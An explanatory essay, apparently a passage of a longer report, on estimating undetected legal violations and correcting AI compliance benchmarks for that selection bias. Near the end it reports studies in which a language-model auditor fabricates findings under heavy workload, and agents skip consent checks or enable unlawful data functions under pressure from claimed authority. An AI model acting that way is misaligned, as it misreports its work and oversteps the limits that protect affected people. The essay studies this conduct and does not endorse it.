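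Auditors, short sellers and lawyers have reasons to look for accounting fraud at large public companies, but nobody comparable checks whether a dental clinic has sold its patient list. A failure to test an AI model for dangerous abilities might leave no victim to complain and no false figure for an auditor to check. The detection rate for privacy violations could be well below a third for secret sales of data and well above a third for unanswered requests for erasure.

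Even within the Andersen study, the detection likelihood for shareholder suits varied with company size, from 0.47 among large companies to 0.29 among smaller ones. The researchers' explanation is that lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company, so more of its misconduct never becomes a case. The data also date from before or around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts, and the study doesn't establish whether that law improved detection.

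Tax compliance varies just as much within one law. According to Johnson, taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy because employers also report them to the IRS. The misreporting rate is about 55% for income that others report little or not at all. An average across both kinds of income would be a poor estimate for either, and an even poorer one for another field of law.

Even for US accounting fraud, uncertainty about the detection rate has a large effect on what a test score means. The study's interval for that rate runs from 0.24 to 0.45. For the assessor that flags 95% of caught violations, the lower bound of 31% on overall recall becomes 23% at the low end of the interval and 43% at the high end. No comparable study provides even an interval for a clinic's secret sale of patient data.

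## Estimating undetected violations from the records alone

Few regulators have random audits, and none can count on a natural experiment such as the collapse of an auditing firm. Economists and statisticians have therefore tried to estimate undetected violations from ordinary enforcement records. These records contain only the caught cases, so every method has to assume something about how detection works, and changing that assumption can change the estimate several-fold.

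### One equation for conduct, one for detection

Konisky and Reenock estimated the number of missing polluters with detection-controlled estimation, a method the economist Jonathan Feinstein presented in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). It has two equations. The first uses facts about an organisation, such as its size, to estimate v, the chance that it commits a violation. The second uses facts about the search, such as which inspector came, to estimate d, the chance that someone detects the violation if there is one.

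A case enters the record only if both things happen:

Pr(recorded) = v × d

Pr(not recorded) = (1 − v) + v × (1 − d) = 1 − v × d

An organisation has no record if it complied, which has probability 1 − v, or if it broke the rule and was not detected, which has probability v × (1 − d). The method assumes that nobody records a violation where there was none.

The likelihood L is the probability that the two equations give to the whole set of records:

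L = ∏ (v_i × d_i) for recorded cases × ∏ (1 − v_i × d_i) for all other cases

The sign ∏ means "multiply together", and i marks the values for one case. A computer tries different weights for the facts in the two equations and keeps those that make L largest.

As with the 40 published decisions against clinics, v and d appear in L only as a product, so the records alone can't separate them. If inspectors record violations at a larger share of rural clinics than city clinics, the rural clinics may be worse or their inspectors more careful. To tell which, the researcher needs something that affects detection but not conduct. If a regulator sends a strict and a lenient inspector to clinics at random and without warning, the two groups of clinics should have about the same violation rate. If the strict inspector then records violations at 12% of clinics and the lenient one at 6%, the strict one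 must be about twice as likely to detect a violation.

Even this gives only the ratio between the inspectors. All of these combinations fit the records:

| Strict inspector detects | Lenient inspector detects | Clinics that break the rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 50% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% | 24% |
| 12% | 6% | 100% |

The method chooses between possible explanations of the records by assuming how detection improves with inspector grade. For example, three grades of inspector might record violations at 4%, 10% and 16% of clinics. The researcher assumes that each step up in grade multiplies the odds of detection (the chance of finding a violation divided by the chance of missing it) by the same factor. The only answer that fits is that 20% of clinics break the rule and the three grades detect 20%, 50% and 80% of violations. The estimated detection rate for the top grade is high because the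 second step up brought a smaller proportional gain in recorded violations than the first.

That inference is fragile. If the top grade had recorded violations at 18% of clinics instead of 16%, the estimated share of clinics that break the rule would be 27%. At 14%, it would be 15%. If the steps between grades aren't equal, the estimate is wrong even with perfect data.

### Tax examiners who find half

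Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied the method to 2,267 US tax returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. The returns came from the IRS's old random audit scheme, so examiners had audited every one. The undetected violations in this study are those the examiners missed.

Examiners often find some of the hidden income on a return but not all of it. Feinstein therefore used one equation for the amount of income that a taxpayer hid and another for the share of it that the examiner found. The second equation included a separate term for each examiner with at least 15 cases. There were 43 such examiners in each year. Some examiners recorded evasion in a quarter of their cases and others in more than 90%, and large differences remained after Feinstein allowed for the kinds of taxpayer each had examined.

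Feinstein estimated that examiners found about half of the hidden income on average. For every dollar they found, he estimated total hidden income of $1.94 in 1982 and $1.96 in 1985, with 90% intervals of roughly $1.60 to $2.40.

The IRS's own estimates give these figures some support. They came largely from a 1976 study in which a second group of examiners rechecked returns using information the first group didn't have. For people who filed a return in 1982, the IRS method gave a tax gap of $46.2 billion and Feinstein's gave $47 billion. Methods this different would be unlikely to agree so closely if either were badly wrong, though both could miss the same well-hidden income.

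Other results are less reassuring. Feinstein estimated that examiners detected overstated deductions slightly less well than unreported income, although overstated deductions leave a paper trail and ought to be easier to detect. When Feinstein instead assumed that examiners had found every overstated deduction, and applied a separate estimate to unreported income, the 1985 total rose from $1.96 to $2.77 for each dollar found, which lowers the detected share from 51% to 36%.

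The model's estimates also suggested that examiners did better on returns with more forms attached. Examiners may try harder on difficult returns. But Feinstein suspects that complicated returns may contain more evasion, in which case the result reflects what taxpayers did rather than how well examiners worked. The number of forms can't be used to separate evasion from detection because it affects both.

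The method in effect finds the examiners who detect the most and measures everyone else against them, so its estimate of the overall level of detection depends on these examiners. Depending on the version of the model, they detected from about 75% to over 90% of hidden income. Feinstein suggests that if the IRS could identify outstanding examiners independently and give them a set of reference cases, their results would help establish the level for the rest.

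The IRS still uses detection-controlled estimation to account for what auditors miss in its random audits. The method compares auditors with the best ones, so it won't reveal an offshore account that even the best can't trace.

### Fraud that looks unrelated to its causes

Nobody assigns investigators to companies at random, so researchers who study corporate fraud have to look for factors that affect detection but not fraud itself. They need to separate the two because, as Wang (2005) points out in *Securities Fraud*, the same feature of a company can push fraud and detection in opposite directions. Suppose that 5% of companies in the news commit fraud and the authorities catch 40% of them, while 10% of obscure companies commit fraud and the authorities catch 20%. Both groups have a recorded fraud rate of 2%, so someone who looked only at recorded fraud would conclude that press coverage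 makes no difference.

Wang's 2013 model of securities fraud, a bivariate probit model, gives each company two hidden scores, one for committing fraud and one for detection. Fraud enters the record only when both scores are above zero. Each score is a weighted sum of the company's features plus a random part that follows a bell curve, and the two random parts may be correlated. If some features affect only fraud and others only detection, the recorded cases are enough to estimate the equations for both scores.

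*Illegal insider trading* applies the same kind of model to trades based on confidential information and finds that recent SEC enforcement deterred such trades. A count of cases alone couldn't show this, since lax and strict monitoring can produce the same count.

Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct*, doubt that there is good reason to assume the exact curves the 2013 model requires. They tested the model on two simulated datasets of 2,000 cases each. In the first, which followed the model's assumptions, the model estimated each case's chance of fraud more accurately than their own method did. In the second, they replaced the straight-line relationships with wavy ones, and the model's estimates were badly wrong.

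The second test favored their own method because they gave it the true pattern of detection, which a researcher with real data wouldn't know. They acknowledge that a wrong pattern could have made its estimates very inaccurate too. Their method differs in requiring the researcher to write the pattern down, where others can dispute it.

### Stating beliefs about detection

Hahn and colleagues applied this approach to SEC accounting enforcement releases, the agency's public notices about accounting cases. Their data cover 6,641 profitable US companies from 2004 to 2010 and contain 25,889 entries, each covering one company in one year. The SEC had issued releases on 0.5% of the entries.

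The records fix this 0.5%, which is the product of prevalence and detection likelihood. Prevalence is therefore

prevalence = share caught / detection likelihood

Since the detection likelihood can't be more than 100%, at least 0.5% of the entries involved misconduct. The data say nothing more about the overall figure:

| If the SEC catches this share of misconduct | then this share of entries involves misconduct |
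|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 30% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 100% |

To get further, Hahn and colleagues stated a prior, a set of beliefs that gives a weight to each possible value of an unknown quantity. (The model of Greek tax fraud similarly used the tax authority's view of its own checks.) They assumed that the chance of discovery averages 30% across companies. They also assumed that discovery was about six times as likely at the company with the most press coverage as at one with none, about twice as likely in industries where employees can earn a reward for reporting fraud, and less likely to have happened yet for recent misconduct.

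A second version of the prior adds the beliefs that companies with a lot of cash can hide misconduct more easily and that companies with high income attract more scrutiny. The researchers combined each version with two settings for how far a company could depart from the expected pattern and two for the highest plausible chance of misconduct at any one company. Overall prevalence did not exceed 15% in any of the eight combinations.

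Changing the prior had a more striking effect on estimates of who commits misconduct. Under the first prior, companies with more cash seemed less likely to commit it. Hahn and colleagues traced this relationship for one company, ConAgra Foods, and found that it reversed under the second prior. The enforcement records were the same both times, so they can't be used to determine whether companies with more cash are more honest or better at concealing misconduct.

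The average detection rate is also not enough to determine prevalence. The table's prevalence of 1.7% at a 30% detection rate holds only if detection is equally likely at every company. Suppose the SEC would catch 55% of misconduct at half of all companies and 5% at the other half, which still averages 30%, and that 0.5% of the companies in each half have a release. Prevalence is then 0.9% in the first half and 10% in the second, or about 5.5% overall. The SEC would be catching only 9% of all misconduct, because most of it happens where detection is weak.

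The data can at least rule out some priors. If the SEC had caught 8% of the companies in one industry, its detection likelihood there couldn't be 5%, because 160% of the companies would have to be offenders.

The ceiling of 15% matches the top of the range in an early draft of the Arthur Andersen study. This is weak confirmation, because Hahn and colleagues assumed a detection rate close to the one that study found. They note that studies with similar assumptions about detection will reach similar conclusions.

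### Counting the overlap between two lists

If two separate sources report violations, the overlap between their lists gives information about undetected violations that one list can't. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are marked.

Suppose inspectors find 200 violations, whistleblowers report 150, and 30 violations are on both lists. The whistleblowers reported 30 of the inspectors' 200, or 15%. If they report 15% of all violations, then their 150 reports are 15% of the total:

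total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different violations, so the other 680 are on neither list. Because the overlap is only 30 cases, the total has a 95% interval of roughly 700 to 1,300, which accounts only for chance.

The calculation assumes that the sources work independently, that each source is equally likely to find any violation, that the number of violations doesn't change in the meantime, and that someone has matched the lists correctly. Enforcement data can break these assumptions in several ways:

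| Situation | Inspectors | Whistleblowers | On both lists | Estimate | True total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All assumptions hold | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inspectors confirm 40 extra cases from whistleblowers' tips | 240 | 150 | 70 | 514 | 1,000 |
| Both sources favour the same easy cases | 200 | 150 | 40 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 15 whistleblowers stay silent because an inspector has already come | 200 | 135 | 15 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
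| Clerks fail to match 6 cases | 200 | 150 | 24 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| Neither source can see a further 500 violations | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Shared leads cause the largest error here. When the inspectors follow up 40 tips, the two lists together still contain 320 violations, but the larger overlap makes it look as if the sources have already found most of what exists. The estimated number of unseen violations falls from 680 to 194. Regulators often share leads, with good reason. For example, HHS opens some of its reviews into privacy violations after repeated complaints about the same organisation, so its lists of reviews and complaints are not independent.

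The estimate can be too low even if inspectors and whistleblowers never communicate. In the third row, half of the 1,000 violations are easy to notice. Inspectors find 30% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and whistleblowers find 25% and 5%. The easy violations appear on both lists more often than they would if all violations were equally easy to notice, so the estimate drops to 750.

The problem in the last row is the hardest to guard against. A clinic might sell its patient list through an owner who works alone, so that no employee knows and no document reaches an inspector. Five hundred such sales would not change the lists of detected violations or the resulting estimate, because capture-recapture estimates only the violations that the sources could have found but happened to miss.

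### How long do cartels last?

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree not to compete, often by fixing prices. Competition authorities want to know what share of cartels they catch, because the smaller that share is, the larger fines must be to deter companies. Researchers have tried to estimate the share from how long known cartels lasted.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used 184 convictions from 1961 to 1988 to estimate that US federal authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a given price-fixing cartel in any one year. Their model assumes that cartels end at a constant rate, so the annual rate is 1 divided by the average duration in years. An average of 6.7 years, for example, implies that about 15% of cartels end each year. Later studies with the same method gave about 13% a year for cases brought by the European Commission and 10.7% for Spain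 (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019, *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*).

Such figures are yearly rates, though people often quote them as the share of cartels that authorities catch. If authorities had a 15% chance of discovering a cartel each year, they would have a 62% chance of discovering it within six years.

Harrington and Wei point out in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that cartels also collapse without the authorities' help, for example because a member starts undercutting the agreed price. The duration data therefore show how often cartels end, but not how often they end because they were discovered. Harrington admits to confusing the two in earlier work.

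Harrington and Wei put the chance that a cartel ends in a given year, for either reason, at 17%. If discovery is equally likely for an active cartel and one that has just collapsed, the share of cartels that authorities ever discover is

share discovered = yearly chance of discovery / yearly chance of ending

All three of these situations would produce the same durations:

| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Share of cartels ever discovered |
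|---:|---:|---:|
| 16% | 1% | 94% |
| 8% | 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 16% | 6% |

Harrington and Wei conclude that the durations provide no basis for estimating how many cartels go undetected. Bryant and Eckard's figure of 13% to 17% is still useful as they presented it, as an upper limit on the yearly chance of discovery.

Harrington and Wei address a different criticism, that discovered cartels last longer or shorter than the rest. They show that if all cartels face the same risks, the discovered ones are a representative sample, because young and old cartels are equally likely to be discovered. When risks differ, unstable cartels tend to end before anyone notices them, which raises the average duration of discovered cartels, while cartels that are easy to discover lower it. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, Harrington and Wei found that the average could be up to 10% too high or 15%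 too low, which is small compared with the gap between 6% and 94%.

### Companies that authorities catch twice

In *A tip of the iceberg?* (2011), the economist Peter Ormosi used repeat offenders instead of durations. He treated each year of European cartel enforcement as a round of trapping and each company as an animal. The study covers 110 cases with 492 companies, from the mid-1980s to 2005. The European Commission had caught 94 of the companies more than once.

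The companies that come back after a gap are the informative ones. If the Commission catches a company in 1990 and 1992 but not in 1991, the model infers that the company was still catchable in 1991 and the Commission missed it. Write s for the chance that a company stays catchable from one year to the next, and p for the chance of catching it in a given year. After the first capture, the probability of this pattern is

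s × (1 − p in 1991) × s × (p in 1992)

Multiplying such terms for all companies gives a likelihood, as in detection-controlled estimation. The best-fitting version has a different p for each year and two values of s, one for the year right after a capture and one for later years.

Ormosi estimated that the Commission caught less than 20% of the companies in all but three years, and often less than 10%. Only 29% of companies stayed catchable in the year after a capture, compared with 88% a year after that. The others may have gone out of business, given up cartels or learned to hide them better, and the model provides no way to distinguish these possibilities. Ormosi's 2014 article of the same name extends the analysis to 2009 and covers 588 companies. García-Verdugo and colleagues report that its yearly estimates mostly lie between 10% and 20%.

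A low case count may mean good conduct or weak monitoring, and a detection rate for each year helps distinguish the two better than a single average does. Ormosi combined the yearly rates with the number of companies caught to estimate how many companies were in cartels. The results suggest that deterrence improved sharply around 1996, when the EU began offering leniency to cartel members who confess.

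Ormosi regards the estimates as upper limits, because they describe only companies that the Commission caught at least once, and the others are presumably harder to catch. Large companies add to this bias, because a group with many divisions may join several cartels, which gives the Commission more chances to catch it than a single division would.

The model could also underestimate the detection rate. García-Verdugo and colleagues report that Park and colleagues criticised it in 2018 for ignoring companies that leave a cartel for a while and then join another. The model may count a company's honest years as years of undetected collusion. Suppose a company is in a cartel every other year and authorities catch it in 30% of those years but never in between. The model would give a detection rate of about 15%, which is again the product of how often the company colludes and how often it is caught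 when it does. Ormosi's defence is that evidence of an old cartel can surface later, so a company can still be caught after it stops colluding. That is true in some cases, but the estimate is a safe upper limit only if honest gaps are rare or the evidence outlasts them.

Companies in the same cartel also tend to be caught together, since one raid or confession can expose all of them. Ormosi found more variation in the data than independent captures would produce and widened the margins of error to allow for it.

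### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it assumes | What it returns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection-controlled estimation | Some fact affects detection but not conduct, and the curves have the right shape | A single estimate of prevalence and of detection | A slightly wrong curve shifts both estimates |
| Partial identification with a prior | The researcher's stated beliefs about detection | A firm minimum for prevalence and a range above it | The range reflects mistaken beliefs |
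| Capture-recapture with two lists | Independent sources, equally visible violations and correct matching | The total number of violations | Shared leads lower the total, and missed matches raise it |
| Repeat captures of companies | Companies remain catchable between captures | A detection rate for each year, for companies caught at least once | Honest years look like escapes |
| Duration of known cartels | A constant rate of ending | An upper limit on the yearly chance of discovery | Readers mistake collapses for discoveries |

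The choice of method depends mostly on what the regulator knows about its own work. If it assigns inspectors at random, as a tax agency might, detection-controlled estimation can at least compare the inspectors reliably. If it records where each lead came from, it can remove cases that one source passed to the other before counting the overlap. If it does neither, a stated prior is the most honest option, and the regulator should publish results for several priors so readers can see how much of the answer comes from the records.

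Using two estimation methods helps only when they would fail for different reasons. Capture-recapture and detection-controlled estimation could give the same number of illegal sales of patient lists and both be far too low, because both rely on sales that somebody found. To learn about sales that leave no trace in complaints or ordinary inspections, a regulator would have to search some clinics in a way it doesn't now.

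## Correcting the score or rebuilding the test set

A developer with even a rough estimate of how often authorities catch each kind of violation can correct a benchmark score without collecting new cases. But the correction only reweights violations already in the record. To learn how an assessor handles violations outside the record, the developer has to find or write new cases.

### Weighting the recorded cases

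Suppose that clinics commit 500 violations of each of two types. Some use patient lists for advertising, and the regulator catches 60% of these because patients complain. Others sell the lists quietly, and the regulator catches 10%. It publishes everything it catches. An assessor flags 95% of the recorded advertising cases and 40% of the recorded sales:

| | Advertising to patients | Quiet sales | Total |
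|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Recorded | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Flagged in the test | 285 | 20 | 305 |
| Weight of each case | 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | |
| Flagged, after weighting | 475 | 200 | 675 |

On the recorded cases, the assessor's recall is 305 / 350, or 87%. Inverse-probability weighting weights each recorded case by the inverse of its chance of being recorded, so each recorded quiet sale counts as ten. The weighted recall is 675 / 1,000, or 67.5%.

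For any number of types, the formula is

weighted recall = Σ (n × r / d) / Σ (n / d)

Σ means "add up over all types", n is the number of recorded cases of a type, r is the recall on them, and d is the chance that a violation of that type is detected, pursued and published, and so enters the record. If the regulator published only half of the quiet sales it caught, d would be 5% and each recorded sale would count as 20.

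The weighted score depends heavily on the 40% figure, which comes from only 50 cases and has a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. Because each quiet sale counts six times as much as an advertising case, the margin of error on the overall score grows from about ±3 points to about ±7. This loss of precision can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give roughly the same precision. The 350 cases here have an effective sample size of about 171.

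Many developers would calculate the interval with the plus-or-minus formula, which relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these intervals are usually much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred cases. For 20 flags out of 50, the formula's error is small. But if the assessor had flagged all 50 sales, the formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, would extend down to a recall of 93%.

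### Where weighting fails

Weighting assumes that the caught violations of each type resemble the missed ones. Suppose the quiet sales that the regulator catches are mostly ones that left an invoice, and the assessor flags 40% of the 50 caught sales but only 20% of the 450 missed ones. It then finds 20 + 90 = 110 of the 500 quiet sales, and its overall recall is 58.5%, but the weighted score is still 67.5%.

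Normally nobody can check how much error remains after weighting, because the missed cases aren't available. Pan and Pan (2026) had the full set in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, so they could. They gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the language model GLM-5.3, changed an intermediate value in each, and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer. It did so for 50.7% of all the problems, but for 58.1% of those it had solved in their original form. Some researchers report results only for problems the model solved, much as an enforcement benchmark reports recall only on violations that somebody caught.

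Pan and Pan then weighted the solved problems by the number of steps that could be changed, a rough measure of difficulty. This removed only 23% to 34% of the 7.4-point gap. Violation type might explain a larger or smaller share of the difference between caught and missed cases than the number of steps explained here, but a developer with only the enforcement record cannot tell which.

A pattern among the examined cases can, in some data, reverse among the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to look for heart disease in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The models learned from patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive heart test, and predicted who would receive a stent or bypass. Among tested patients, the AUC was 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, it was 0.381 to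 0.478, which is worse than random guessing, though the researchers had to use serious heart problems within 30 days as a substitute outcome for this group.

The substitute outcome could explain some of that drop, but Schubert and colleagues propose a mechanism that would cause a reversal. Doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with hidden disease.

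If inspectors visit clinics with tidy files only after an insider's tip, tidy files will be associated with violations in the enforcement record, and a model trained on that record may learn to treat good filing as a sign of violations. Weights calculated from the files can't fix this, because the tips aren't in the files.

Weighting also cannot correct for a type of violation that nobody catches, because there are no cases to weight and the weight would be 1 / 0. If clinics committed 500 violations of a third type and the regulator caught none, the weighted score would stay at 67.5%, although recall on all 1,500 violations could be anywhere from 45% to 78%.

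### When the detection estimate is wrong

Estimates of detection can be off several-fold, whether they come from random audits or from the records alone. In the clinic example, this is what happens to the score if the developer keeps 60% for advertising but changes the figure for quiet sales:

| Assumed chance of catching a quiet sale | Implied number of quiet sales | Weighted recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
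| 5% | 1,000 | 58% |
| 10% | 500 | 67.5% |
| 20% | 250 | 77% |
| 60% | 83 | 87% |

The last row is the unweighted score. A developer who reports 87% without correction in effect assumes that the regulator catches quiet sales as often as advertising.

The score depends only on the ratio between the two detection rates. If the true rates were 30% and 5%, there would be twice as many violations of each type, but the weighted recall would still be 67.5%. This makes the developer's job somewhat easier, since they may be able to establish that authorities catch one type about six times as often as the other without knowing either rate.

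If the developer knows only that the regulator catches between 5% and 20% of quiet sales, it can justify only a recall range of 58% to 77%. Including the sampling error from the 50 cases widens that range to roughly 50% to 81%. A hospital that needs a recall of at least 60% might buy the system if it saw only the figure "67.5%". With the range, it would see that the evidence doesn't establish whether the system meets that requirement.

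*Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection* (2026) describes a similar tool for studying risk. It starts from an observed link between past and future events and calculates what the true link would be at each plausible detection probability. The calculation shows what someone has to assume about detection to believe a given result, but it can't establish that detection was uneven.

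A range can also account for caught violations being easier to detect than missed ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) applies this approach to consumer lending. Researchers state how much the unlabelled cases might differ from labelled ones with the same recorded features, then report every level of performance consistent with that assumption. For the clinics, a developer might assume that recall on missed violations is within 20 points of recall on caught violations of the same type. Overall recall would then be between 54.5% and 77.5%, compared with 31% to 96% without that assumption. Readers who find 20 points too optimistic can use a larger number.

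### Reviewing unpenalised cases at random

Developers can also look for missed violations by having experts review a random sample of cases that never led to a penalty. Suppose the experts review 300 cases and find no violations. If 1% of all unpenalised cases were violations, the chance of drawing 300 lawful ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

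Such a result can also be used to estimate how often the regulator detects violations. If there are 10,000 clinics and the regulator caught 40 selling lists, then at most about 100 of the others did so unnoticed, and the regulator catches at least 29% of such violations. Finding three violations among the 300 would leave more uncertainty, since the rate of undetected violations could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9% and the likelihood of detection anywhere from 12% to 66%.

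The review also produces lawful test cases whose labels don't depend on the absence of a penalty. But like random audits, it collects violations slowly when they are rare.

Sampling suspicious cases more heavily speeds this up, as long as every case has some known chance of selection. Suppose 10,000 files contain 100 violations, and a risk score flags 1,000 suspicious files that contain 60 of them. Experts review half of the suspicious files and one in 20 of the rest, 950 in total. They should find about 30 violations in the first group and two in the second. Weighting each violation by the inverse of its chance of selection gives 30 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 100, the right total. A plain random sample of 950 would be expected to find nine or ten violations. The drawback of the weighted sample is that two cases supply 40% of the estimate.

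Pinterest has used this approach every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its policies. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small added amount gives every post some chance of being selected. Pinterest sets these chances itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them, as someone working with enforcement records would.

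Across Pinterest's policies, the estimated prevalence of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that complaints are a poor measure of violations. Outsiders can't check the comparison because Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential.

Pinterest has a language model label the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. The model's false alarms then need attention, because violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues give this relation, where r is the reviewer's recall and f its false-positive rate:

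measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

If 1% of clinics break a rule and the reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the measured share is 1.9%, almost double the true share. Solving for the true share corrects this, but requires measuring the reviewer's recall and false-positive rate on expert-labelled cases. If the reviewer and the assessor under test are similar models, they may also miss the same violations, and the benchmark would count those misses as correct.

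Reviewers should therefore sample the cases an assessor passed as well as those it flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes this point about social science data labeled by a language model. False alarms are easy to measure because few cases are flagged, while misses are scattered among the many more that are not. In the study's application, correcting the misses removed all of the bias, and correcting the false alarms removed none. The paper also hides the outcome being studied from reviewers. In a compliance review, the equivalent would be hiding the assessor's verdict.

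Random review removes the bias that comes from who complains and whom an authority pursues. But hired experts assign the labels instead of an authority, and they can only recognise violations that left evidence in the files they read.

### Planting violations

A developer can avoid searching for violations by inserting one into realistic files. For the quiet sale, this might mean adding two documents to a year of a clinic's email: an invoice to a data broker and an exported spreadsheet. Nobody had to catch the violation, and the developer knows where it is. The assessor would also have to find the relevant documents itself, whereas in a written enforcement decision they are already identified.

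In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) did this by using Gemini 2.0 Flash to insert almost 24,000 flaws into about 7,500 contracts. Some flaws contradict another part of the same contract and others conflict with the law. There are five kinds of each, including omissions and ambiguous wording. The researchers used a second round of prompts, supplied with legal texts, to discard weak flaws. Three experts in language processing then reviewed a sample and accepted 98.58% of it. A lawyer confirmed that the categories were realistic, but the reviewers who checked individual flaws weren't lawyers.

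One task was to say whether a contract had any flaw, with unaltered contracts mixed in. On the larger of the two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged at least 90% of the altered contracts in every category. Its accuracy was only 47% to 50%, which implies that it also flagged about 95% of the originals. An enforcement benchmark without lawful cases would have made this system look excellent. (Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since real contracts can contain flaws that nobody planted.)

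Llama 3.3's detection rate in that collection also varied by type of conflict with the law. It found 67% to 70% of the conflicts in each of four types, but 6.8% of those in the fifth, structural flaws such as broken cross-references. The average across the five, 57%, is too low for the first four types and far too high for the fifth.

Workload also affects how a system performs. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) planted absurdities in real academic documents and gave a language model more and more of these documents to check. The model invented plausible absurdities instead of reporting that it couldn't keep up. A test with one short file at a time would miss this failure, so a developer should vary the amount of material and include batches with nothing planted.

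Planted violations are also a selected sample, because the developer decides how visible their traces are. Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the generating model influenced the flaws, and warn against treating a strong score as certification for deployment. The score also doesn't show how common each type of violation is, so estimating overall recall still requires weights from another source.

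### Writing cases from the rule

For a law that authorities have hardly enforced, the developer may have to build test cases from the text of the rule. *AIReg-Bench* does this for the EU AI Act. GPT-4.1 mini generated descriptions of fictional AI systems for eight uses, such as exam proctoring and credit scoring. For each system and each of five articles of the Act, it outlined ways to comply or fail to comply, then wrote an excerpt from the system's technical documentation. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

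The labels came from six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, and not from the intended answers. Three of them rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.651. The researchers consider this too low for strong conclusions. One credit-scoring system was rated 1, 5 and 5. Enforcement records usually contain only one authority's decision, so they do not show this kind of disagreement.

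The researchers compared ten models' ratings with the experts' median rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of it on all but seven excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini rated compliance higher than the experts in 54.2% of cases and lower in 1.7%, a leniency that would be dangerous in an assessor. These results don't depend on what a regulator caught, but they do depend on what GPT-4.1 mini could generate and on documents written to persuade a reader that a system complies.

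*FinGuard* (2026) likewise generated financial test cases from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, with expert annotation. Its own 8-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones on the resulting benchmark. Some of that lead may come from familiarity, since the same process produced the model's training data.

Tests of AI agents need a different design because they have to record what the agents do. Lichkovski and colleagues wrote 60 requests for EU-Agent-Bench and expanded them to 600 by rewording. In the published part, the agent works for a car insurer and can switch functions on or off. One request is to summarise a dashcam video, including relevant sounds. If the agent turns on voice or face detection, the trial counts as illegal. A program scores each trial by comparing the agent's settings with a list, so the scoring needs no complaint or judge.

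That list is stricter than the law. The researchers acknowledge that the GDPR allows some of these actions, for instance where a contract makes them necessary. The agent was also told to be "as comprehensive as you can", which may have led it to switch everything on. The best model's legality rate of 55.3% is therefore better evidence of carelessness than of how often an insurer's agent would break the law.

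The design also introduces a new form of selection. The researchers discarded every trial in which the agent didn't use the required function, which left only about 30% of trials in the worst category. If cautious agents were less likely to use the function, the discarded trials would have included some of the most lawful behaviour. Ten wordings of one request are also not independent cases, and when the researchers allowed for this, the margin of error for Qwen3 8B grew from about 3 points to 8.

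*Beyond Goodhart's Law* automates nearly every step of building and scoring its benchmark, MAC-Bench. Language-model agents extracted 847 rules from sources such as the GDPR, China's privacy law and cybersecurity standards, and turned them into 4,128 scenarios. They also built a working environment for each scenario, with databases and file systems that log every action. The agent being tested might have to produce a salary report while someone claiming to be the chief executive demands it immediately and waives the usual checks. An automatic auditor then reviews the whole log, so it can detect a skipped consent check that the finished report wouldn't reveal.

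Without pressure, six models had average compliance rates of 94% to 99%, with severe violations given more weight. When the scenarios combined authority with urgency, the rates of twelve models ranged from 18% to 52%, although most still completed more than 90% of their tasks. Compliance also depended on the software that coordinated the agents. With GPT-4o under pressure, it was 72.1% in a single-agent setup and 38.5% in a hierarchy of agents, where the researchers suspect that no agent took responsibility for the whole.

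The logs remove detection bias inside the simulation. But automatic extraction can turn a passage that imposes no duty into a "rule", as happened with SB 53 in OmniCompliance-100K, and that error would then carry into the scenario and the audit. The results also don't show how often real executives apply this kind of pressure.

| Test | Selection it removes | Selection it adds |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUSE | Which flaws led to a dispute | Flaws that Gemini could write and other prompts accepted |
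| AIReg-Bench | Which AI systems an authority investigated | Eight uses, five articles and one model's ideas of a breach |
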